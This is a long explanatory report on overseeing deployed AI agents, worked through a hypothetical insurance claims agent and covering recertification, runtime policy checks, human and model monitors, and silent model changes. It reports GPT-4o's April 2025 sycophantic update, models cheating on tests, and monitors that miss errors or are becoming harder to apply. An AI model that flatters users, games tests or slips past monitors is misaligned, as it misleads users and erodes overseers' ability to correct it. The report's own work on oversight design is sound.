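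Some disagreements come from chance, since an agent can decide the same claim differently on two runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching from Sonnet to Opus changed the outcome on up to 17.4% of tasks, but repeated runs of a single model, clicking without any skill, also differed on up to 10.4%. The insurer could run the old version twice to see how much disagreement to expect when the agent hasn't changed.

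The insurer now has an inconclusive result and a retirement date. It can gather more evidence by having the new version decide live claims in the background while the old version's decisions still count. A week of this gives 7,000 claims and perhaps 140 disagreements, which take about 12 hours to check at five minutes each. Suppose the new version makes 70 new errors and avoids 68 old ones. The interval is now about −0.3 to +0.4 points, so the version passes. The insurer should fix the size of this second test in advance and not keep testing until the version passes. Even one extra attempt can nearly double the chance of approving a version that is worse by the full 0.5 points, from 2.5% to almost 5%.

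A background test can't cover everything, because the new version can't write to a customer to ask for a missing receipt. The insurer therefore releases it in stages, starting with 5% of claims, then a quarter, then all of them. If the new version got 10% of live claims wrong, a week at the first stage would produce 35 wrong decisions, compared with 700 under a full release. That week's 350 claims would be enough to reveal a failure this large, but not a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5%. The insurer also has to keep the old version available until the last stage is complete.

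Finally, someone renews the certificate or refuses to. AIUC suggests a range of outcomes, including conditional approval, restriction, suspension and retirement. If the second test had failed too, the insurer might have let the agent settle only claims under $300 and given the rest to staff. A renewed certificate would name the new version, its test results, the events that void the certificate and a new end date. It is less clear who should make the final decision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists who can suspend or revoke an approval, and what evidence justifies recertification, among the open research questions.

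### The cost of frequent renewal

The biggest practical problem is that assessments take too long. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an AIUC-1 assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks, so it can't be repeated every month to renew a one-month certificate. It also can't be completed before every model change, because Microsoft may give customers on automatic upgrades only two weeks' notice of a new default model.

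Many certificates would also lapse at the same time. Almost all prominent agents run on models from three families, so retiring one model could send thousands of organisations to the same few assessors in the same fortnight. Han found similar concentration in American mortgage lending, where two underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states. Those figures show shared dependence, not simultaneous failures, but a rule that voids certificates when the model changes would make all the agents that depend on that model lose certification at once.

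Supporters reply that an assessor could prepare the tests in advance and rerun only the relevant ones, as in the example above. Hsu and colleagues also propose certifying a shared platform once, so that every agent built on it inherits the result for the controls they share. BNY, a large American bank, runs more than 125 AI uses on a single platform, and checking the platform's common payment and access limits once would save a lot of repeated work. But a material change to the platform would void every Profile that depends on it, and a platform certificate covers only containment, so each agent's decisions would still need their own test.

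Targeted retesting also has a limit, because the organisation has to know what a change did not affect. In Han's second study, rearranging the agents altered half the decisions, although the model and the policy stayed the same. For an agent like the claims agent, rerunning the stored claims after every change probably takes less work than debating which changes are safe. Full outside assessments could then happen yearly or after major changes.

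### Who pays the assessor

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three objections to AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent to certify and what counts as part of it. It also chooses its auditor, and auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. The Cloud Security Alliance article adds that AIUC's team also helps applicants find and fix gaps before the audit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

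AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. A company that mainly earned commission on policies backed by another insurer would have more to gain from issuing certificates than from refusing them. In its submission, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across many institutions at once.

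The Illinois bill is stricter about money. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also get access to all the material it reasonably needs. These rules would suit certifiers of agents too, although they still let the developer choose and pay its auditor and switch to another the next year. Hsu and colleagues leave to later work the qualifications and conflict rules for Level 3 assessors, and whether a central registry should spot-check Profiles. Until somebody settles these questions, the trustworthiness of a Level 3 Profile would depend on the firm that signed it.

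### Certificates that outlive the agent they describe

A vendor can keep a certificate on its website after replacing the model that the auditors tested. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This is sensible advice for a company choosing a vendor, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim the agent has already refused.

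Hsu and colleagues propose linking the certificate to the agent's digital credentials. Whenever the claims agent tried to make a payment, the payment system could check that the agent's Profile was still valid and refuse if the insurer had suspended the Profile. Staff would then have a strong reason to renew the certificate on time. They would also have a reason to classify changes as immaterial, since reporting one material change could stop 1,000 claims a day. An independent assessor should therefore sample the changes that the insurer classed as immaterial and rerun the stored claims to test some of them.

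## The runtime view: automated checks that restrict an agent while it works

Hsu and colleagues propose a payment system that checks an agent's certificate before releasing money, which is a simple runtime control. Supporters of the runtime view want similar controls on everything an agent does. Software would check each action before it takes effect, block those that break a rule, and reduce the agent's permissions at signs of trouble. People would write the rules and decide when to restore the permissions.

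### The case for checking every action

The claims agent decides a claim about every 90 seconds. If a fault made it pay $1,000 on every claim, it could pay out about $1 million between one daily check and the next. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, borrow or invest "at speed and scale".

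*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the usual safeguards are insufficient. Tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions, as *VITAL* also points out, and testing long sequences costs more than most deployers can afford. Reviewing finished work misses some errors and comes too late for irreversible ones. The paper concludes that agents need to be assessed while they work, although it proposes doing this through closer human supervision.

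Some rules can only be applied while the agent is working. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must run a privacy check before it uses personal data. Whether an action breaks this rule depends on what the agent did earlier in the same task. Similarly, the claims agent has permission to look up insurance policies and make payments, but it is wrong for it to make a payment without looking up the policy first. A list of permitted tools would not prevent this.

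### One claim through the governance loop

A governance loop is an automated cycle that observes an agent, compares its behaviour with a rule or threshold, restricts the agent if necessary and records the result. Designs for very different agents have similar parts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, lists policy checks, monitoring, interruption when something looks wrong, recovery, human approval and override, and a log.

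Suppose a customer claims $640 for a storm-damaged television, and the agent decides to pay. Before any money moves, software between the agent and the payment system intercepts the request, along with the amount, the account, the claim number and the trace so far.

The software then checks the request against rules that a computer can apply, often called policies as code. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives examples such as blocking access to password files and referring payments above a threshold to a person. Most of its rules are fixed conditions, but it adds a check by a language model for commands that delete files, because a fixed rule can't easily distinguish a routine clean-up from a disastrous deletion.

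A rule can also cover many actions together. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the example of a shared file store that was not set up for collaboration. If more than five users or agents have written to it within 24 hours and are reading one another's files, a security officer must approve any further write, even though each write would be acceptable by itself.

The claims agent could have rules of all these kinds.

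| Rule for a payment | What the software examines | If the payment breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It must not exceed the current limit | The amount | Pass it to staff |
| The agent must have looked up the policy first | Earlier steps in the trace | Block it |
| The account must belong to the policyholder | Customer records | Block it |
| One account may receive at most three payments a month | Past payments | Pass it to staff |
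| The evidence must support the claim | A judge model's reading of the file | Pass it to staff |

The $640 payment passes all five checks and goes ahead. If it had been the fourth payment to the same account that month, it would have waited for a claims handler. A claims handler can't override a block, so the insurer should block only actions that are never acceptable. In every case the software logs the request, the result and the version of the rules it applied.

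### An alarm cuts the payment limit to $100

Besides checking single payments, the loop can change the agent's permissions when evidence of a wider problem builds up. Suppose staff re-examine a sample of the agent's decisions every day and one day find more wrongful payments than chance would explain. The software immediately cuts the agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $100 and notifies the manager responsible.

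If 200 of the 1,000 daily claims are for $100 or less, the most the agent could pay wrongly in a day without a person's approval falls from $1 million to $20,000. Those 200 customers still get a quick decision, which they wouldn't if the insurer shut the agent down. But staff now have to settle the other 800 claims, even if the alarm was false. At five minutes each, that takes about 67 hours a day, or more than eight people's work.

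The new limit also has to apply to payments that have been approved but not yet released. If the agent approved the $640 payment at 9:58 and the payment system releases it at 10:05, a check made at 9:58 is out of date. The payment system therefore needs to compare the amount with the current limit when it releases the payment.

A lower payment limit does not prevent wrongful refusals. If the alarm had gone off because the agent was refusing valid storm claims, the insurer would have needed a different restriction, such as sending every refusal to staff. The loop therefore needs several possible responses, and the insurer has to decide in advance which one each alarm triggers.

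The limit should return to $1,000 only after a review, even if the alarm has stopped. The agent has paid no claims above $100 in the meantime, so there is no new evidence about how it handles them. Staff first need to find the cause, correct it and test the agent on larger claims, as they would for recertification. They could then raise the limit to $300 for a week before restoring it fully. The log should record who approved each increase and on what evidence.

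### How a written policy becomes an enforceable rule

A company's policy might require the treasury department to approve high-value payments. Software can't enforce this until somebody specifies which payments count as high-value, whose approval is valid and how to prove that approval was given. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write such policies for agents. "Deontic" refers to the logic of duty and permission. The system uses permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that waive an obligation. It also lets the company state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

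The system applies these rules in three steps. It first intercepts an action and reduces it to the actor, the operation and the target, discarding any credential from an issuer that the policy doesn't trust. A separate rule engine then permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default because no rule allows it. Finally, the software enforces that decision, which the language model can't change. The system also denies the action if the engine crashes or takes too long.

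The engine can apply a rule about a category to everything listed under it. For example, a hospital could prohibit an agent from reading protected health information and list genetic test results as one type. If the hospital later added treatment plans to the list, the prohibition would cover them without anyone rewriting the rule.

One of their examples is an agent that makes payments for a company.

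| Written policy | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| The agent may not make a high-value payment by itself | Prohibition |
| It may do so with a treasury officer's approval | Permission that overrides the prohibition |
| Someone must report the payment to the authorities within 15 days | Obligation that comes with the permission |
| Payments to certain exempt customers need no report | Dispensation |

The example also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In the printed code, the only permission to pay applies to payments with treasury approval. Since the system denies anything that no rule permits, it would refuse even a $20 payment without approval, unless another policy allowed it. The code also requires a report for every approved payment, whereas the accompanying text requires one only for payments above a reporting threshold. In a live system, the first error would block ordinary payments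 and the second would send the authorities reports they don't need. An insurer should test its rules on past cases before relying on them.

Joshi and colleagues want the rules to prevent "authority creep", in which a company gradually relaxes the approvals an agent needs until a cautious pilot becomes a high-risk system that nobody decided to create. If the payment limit is part of the policy, raising it means changing a rule, which requires authorisation and leaves a record. This would help with the OCC's concern that an agent's risk can rise while its model stays the same. But it wouldn't stop an authorised manager from approving a reckless increase.

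They built a prototype and measured its speed on a single computer. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, mostly spent communicating with the rule engine. If the claims agent took ten steps on each of its 1,000 daily claims, the checks would add less than two minutes a day, so speed is no obstacle to checking every action. Joshi and colleagues also cite advice from American and allied cybersecurity agencies to check policy at every call, not only when an agent starts up.

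The prototype simulated the credential check and is not yet fully connected to commercial agent software. The examples show what the rules can express, but no experiment measured how many harmful actions they would stop. The system can reliably assign the agent an obligation, such as filing a report, but it can only track whether the agent meets the deadline.

Rules of this kind also can't catch poor judgment within the limits, such as refusing a valid claim after misreading a date.

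### Permissions that follow the evidence

One response is to make an agent's permissions depend on how much evidence there is that its judgment is good. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose the insurer tested its agent on claims from two ordinary years, and then a flood covers half the region. The test result is still valid, but it shows little about how the agent handles flood claims. The agent may need tighter limits even though nothing in its configuration has changed.

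In Shajari's design, the owner first sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Evidence that is both valid and applicable supports specific claims about the agent, for example that its current model is reliable. A policy translates those claims into permissions at or below the ceiling. When a relevant condition changes, the system identifies which evidence depended on it and recalculates the permissions.

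Every set of permissions has a version number, which goes up when the permissions change. The system labels each action it approves with the current number. If that number is out of date when the action is about to take effect, the system rejects the action. This would catch the $640 payment that was waiting in the queue when the insurer cut the limit.

Shajari tested the design on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The 48 software tests covered six situations.

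| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a kind of trade outside its declared permissions | The system blocks it before it reaches the broker |
| A different model replaces the one in the evidence | The agent's permissions shrink |
| The market enters conditions that the evidence doesn't cover | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent can only propose practice trades |
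| Two owners with different policies face the same change | One cuts the limit to $1,000 and ends live trading, while the other allows live orders up to $5,000 |
| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing happens |
| The agent presents an order approved before its permissions shrank | The system rejects it without contacting the broker |

When the market returned to normal, the system restored the $10,000 limit. That makes sense if outside conditions caused the reduction, since the original evidence applies again once those conditions pass. But the claims agent's limit fell because of the agent's own mistakes, so its old test results can't justify restoring the limit. Shajari suggests reducing permissions faster than restoring them, and adding a waiting period so that they don't repeatedly change back and forth.

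These results confirm that the software follows its rules, but they don't show that it can detect danger, because the market change was given to the system as an input. Shajari did not test alarms based on an agent's behaviour, such as the one that cut the claims agent's limit. The stale order never left the test computer, and a real broker might accept an order between the last check and a change in permissions. The system also can't respond to a change that no monitor has reported, such as a silent update.

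In the fourth test, both owners knew the same facts, but one allowed live orders five times as large as any the other's agent could propose. Evidence doesn't determine permissions by itself, so anyone who assesses such a system has to examine the policy as well as the evidence.

### Hospital agents and the Australian control tower

An organisation with dozens of agents also has to keep track of who owns them and which ones still have access to its systems. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, address this problem in a design for hospitals that they first posted in January 2026 and revised in May. It has five layers:

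- a register that names an owner for every agent
- a coordinator that settles conflicts, so that an agent planning a patient's discharge can't overrule one that has raised a concern about medication
- limits on the patient information that each agent can see and remember
- a rule engine that checks every action, with supervisor agents and a kill switch
- an expiry date for every agent, after which the system withdraws its credentials

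The fourth layer is a governance loop, and the fifth resembles a certificate that expires. In this design, runtime checks are one part of managing an agent from approval to retirement. One proposed measure is the share of tool calls for which the log contains a decision and the version of the policy behind it. An auditor could check this without judging whether the decisions were right.

Prakash and colleagues simulated the design in three invented hospitals that started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. In each of six months, the agents could have problems such as drifting outside their approved role or losing their owner. The design reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, results that the researchers call projections. But they assumed that the full design could detect 78% to 92% of problems and that a hospital without governance would detect none, so a large reduction was almost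 certain.

The simulation is more useful for showing what the benefits depend on. When adoption of the design stalled partway, the medium-sized hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.111 under the expected timetable. When the central system partly failed, incidents rose about 2.8 times because the agents kept working with much weaker checks. Joshi and colleagues' rule engine would instead deny every action during a failure. For the claims agent, that would create a backlog that staff could clear later. A hospital can't always wait, so it would have to decide for each agent whether stopping or continuing without checks is more dangerous.

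The Australian Government's AI technical standard has an addendum on agents that includes similar ideas. Agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. This may include checking that an agent stays within its permitted scope, watching the sequence of its actions, and looking for stale or corrupted memory. Agencies "should" also set up a "control tower", a central layer where managers can see which agents are running, what they cost, what risks they pose, and whether they comply with the rules. It may collect data in real time, keep audit trails, and recommend or automate responses to incidents.

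The requirement to monitor is therefore stronger than the recommendation to centralise monitoring. Automatic restriction is only one of the tower's possible functions. Another is keeping each agent on the best available model for performance, cost and quality. This could undermine recertification if the tower moved an agent to a cheaper model before anyone had tested the new configuration.

### People and software as reviewers

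Many of these designs pass difficult cases to a person, which helps only if that person is paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the software and stop forming their own view of the task, and after many requests they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, because the log doesn't show how carefully each request was reviewed.

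Reports from users suggest that the problem is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with people's files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they otherwise faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

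Clearer information may not be enough for people to catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they read the agent's trace, they missed small errors with large effects. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy. An insurer that gave its claims handlers a better display could therefore approve claims faster while making just as many mistakes.

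More human review can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Suppose a claims handler has a capacity of 25 cases and receives 100 payments, of which ten, scattered at random, are wrong. The handler's average reliability over all 100 is about 56%, so they catch between five and six of the wrong ones. If software sent the handler only the 25 most suspicious payments, and these included seven of the wrong ones, the handler would catch all seven.

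Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents. With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, but only 42% of the dangerous ones did when 64% of all actions were sent. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test real people. Still, the model gives the insurer a reason to ask how many cases each reviewer gets, as well as how many the software escalates.

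Software doesn't get tired, but it still makes errors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one advanced agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In Turan's experiment, a language model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions. It could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost all the safe ones too. The experiment included many deliberately difficult cases, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer false alarms.

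Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but an insurer would have to settle such differences before it could say whether its judge model was right.

Reducing false alarms can increase missed cases. To reduce false alarms, AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that looks for models cheating in its tests. It treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. In December 2026, AISI reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

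For the claims agent, combining software and people looks better than using either alone. Suppose a judge model catches nine of the ten wrong decisions each day and also flags 5% of the 990 correct ones. Staff would then have about 59 claims to review, which would take five hours instead of the 83 needed to review all 1,000. If each handler could review 25 a day, the insurer would need three handlers. But five out of six flagged claims would have been correctly decided, so the handlers might still start to overrule the judge out of habit.

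Adding a second judge model may help less than it seems to. If each judge misses one error in ten, only one in 100 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten still gets through if both run on the same model and misread invoices in the same way. Shajari makes a similar point about monitors that are separate from an agent on paper but share its data, infrastructure or administrators. A fixed rule, or a claims handler who looks at the original invoice before reading the agent's summary, is more likely to catch an error that the models share.

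Existing research doesn't yet show how the insurer should divide the work between its handlers and the judge model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of human oversight either use artificial tasks or are largely conceptual. Unlike many deployers, though, the insurer can eventually find out whether most of its decisions were right. Turan argues that where the right answer can be known, an organisation should measure people and software against it and use whichever does better. The insurer could give the same few hundred past claims to its handlers and to the judge model, and compare the results separately for small claims, storm claims and suspected forgeries.

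## Whether an approved agent stays the same, and what ordinary software oversight misses

An approval is useful only while the agent behaves as it did when it was tested. Companies already have ways to control ordinary software after release, and an agent is partly ordinary software. Whether it needs more than these controls depends on how it changes in use.

### What ordinary software oversight assumes

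Suppose the insurer settled claims with a conventional program. Version control would record every edit to the code, who made it and when, and would let the team restore an earlier version. Before each release, the team would run regression tests on stored claims to check that the program's answers were still correct. Once the program was running, staff would get automatic alerts if it slowed down, stopped responding or failed to complete a payment, and security software would monitor for intrusions. These methods cost little and are well established, and they work equally well on the conventional parts of an agent, such as its connection to the payment system.

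Ordinary software oversight assumes that a program's behaviour changes only when somebody releases a new version. It also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow, and that a failure produces an error a machine can recognise. These assumptions are usually close enough to true for conventional software, although a rounding mistake, for example, can underpay customers for years without producing an error message.

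Narayanan and Nagaraj find a similar premise in banks' model rules, which assume that a model's weights, inputs and outputs stay the same until an explicit change event. An agent can change without such an event, for example when its provider updates the model. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund that trades on news and uses a vendor's model to turn articles into numbers. If the vendor upgraded the model, the fund's returns could change even though the data feed, the model and the portfolio software each worked correctly, so no alert would go off. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens.

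### Changes without a release

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in hosted models. Every hour, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first words. These probabilities shift if the provider alters the model or the systems that run it. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

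Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they observed those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years. That result is consistent with a true rate of nearly one change per endpoint every two years. The researchers also set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one host, Nebius, told them it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities also doesn't show that a model's answers got worse.

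For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1, in September 2025 and again a year later, whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. Both rounds used the same prompts, with 5,400 requests in each. The model favoured graduates of elite universities both times, but by about a fifth less in 2026. Its preference for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the results were close to those of the second round, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation.

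The finding is tentative. The overall pattern differed significantly between the two years, but no single difference remained significant in the stricter of Facchini's two analyses. The 2025 records also don't include the label of the model that answered, and the results can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it with another.

Providers' documents leave room for either kind of change. Facchini reports that OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises not to change a dated model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but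 a company that only looked at the model's answers could easily miss the switch. OpenAI and Mistral both have a general policy of giving six months' notice before retiring a model, but each gave three months for its model that Facchini had audited. OpenAI's policy does allow shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

A routine server change can also affect quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread work across the servers, and two days later the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese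 characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic had not released a new model, and its usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### The same claim, a different answer

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual experiment in which a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper presents this as a sign of an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure. The difference could also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same request on the same day.

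Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but the output can still vary because providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which their computers add up numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a word. One different word can lead an agent to make a different tool call, and everything after that may differ too.

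Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistently agents perform when they repeat a task. They tested agents built on 15 models, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero if the provider allowed it. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

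Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on other attempts. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the result. However, most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned its data in a different format, problems that would stop many conventional programs. These benchmark results come from one agent design per set of tasks, and an agent with a narrower job might be steadier.

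This variation changes what the insurer can learn from a regression test. If the claims agent decides a borderline claim correctly nine times in ten, it has a 59% chance of passing the same test five times in a row. The insurer can still estimate the overall error rate from 1,000 stored claims, but a pass on one of them doesn't guarantee the same decision next time.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Error alerts also miss failures that look like normal service, such as refusing a valid claim. In the airline tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which an alert for failed payments would not detect. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a hosted model's behaviour can also change while its speed and uptime look normal.

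OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because the company published what each of its checks had found. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of customers' feedback, memory and fresher data.

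During this kind of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model learns to write higher-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

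OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, behaviour and usefulness | Results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
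| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for |

The measurements were good but a few experts were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to release the new version. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

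The trial failed because it relied on users' approval. Users liked the flattery, so the fault made the results look better. The insurer could make the same mistake with customer satisfaction scores, which would probably rise if its agent started paying doubtful claims.

Version control worked well here, since OpenAI had an earlier model to return to. But users had little warning, because the company expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail. OpenAI also had an unusually large number of users who could complain. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, while the insurer would have seen only 2,000 claims over the same weekend.

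OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. ChatGPT was mainly answering questions in this case, so the episode is evidence about model updates, not about agents' use of tools.

### Memory, new kinds of work and growing trust

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what it remembers or forgets. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces one of the faults behind the spring 2026 complaints to an efficiency measure introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn in that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive.

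This change did go through a release. It passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and finding the cause took over a week.

There is less evidence on memory that builds up over time. OpenAI says users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that they do so in general. Neither company reports how an agent's error rate changes as its memory fills, so the insurer would have to learn this from its own claims.

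There is much more field data on how people give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical stretch hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was gradual, with no jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

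The longest stretches then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users had doubled and people returning from their holidays brought narrower work tasks instead of hobby projects. If so, the agent's measured behaviour changed because its users and their tasks had changed. The claims agent's measured behaviour would change in a similar way in its first wet winter.

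Experienced users also supervise differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrusted the tool probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

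Later figures suggest that approval is often a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. In August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several subscription plans so that an automated check replaced most requests for approval. Users who had set their own default kept it, and large business customers still had to opt in. A company that had approved the tool because staff confirmed each action would have needed to notice this change.

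All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and they mostly concern programmers. The AI Agent Index found a related pattern in the documentation of business agents. These agents operate at autonomy level one or two during design, with people closely involved, but at levels three to five once deployed. An assessor who tested an agent only during design would have seen a more closely supervised system than the one in use.

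### Non-linear autonomy

Autonomy is non-linear when freedom of action, or its consequences, grows out of proportion to the change that caused it. In Claude Code, for example, a user who is tired of approving small Python programs can add a one-line permission rule that allows all of them. Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, that rule removes nearly every limit on the agent.

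New tools can have a similar effect. Suppose the claims agent has five tools and makes four tool calls in a row, with repeats allowed. It can follow 5⁴, or 625, different sequences. Adding a sixth tool raises the number to 6⁴, or 1,296. The insurer's earlier tests could not have covered the 671 sequences that include the new tool, which are more than half of the total.

The count mainly shows how quickly an agent's possible behaviour outgrows its tests, and it is a poor measure of risk. Many sequences are pointless, such as four weather lookups in a row, and the total is the same whether the sixth tool reads a calendar or changes customers' bank details. A $1,000 limit in the payment system also applies to all 1,296 sequences.

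Small losses of reliability add up in a similar way. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, as in Nagaraj and Lee's formula, a 20-step task succeeds 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. A drop of one percentage point per step therefore lowers the task's success rate by 15 points. But that drop doubles the failure rate per step, while the failure rate per task slightly less than doubles, from 18% to 33%.

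Real agents don't follow this formula closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a baseline because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next. If the claims agent corrected half its mistakes, its success rate over 20 steps would be about 90% at the higher reliability and 82% at the lower. But recovery may be hard. The paper cites records of a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

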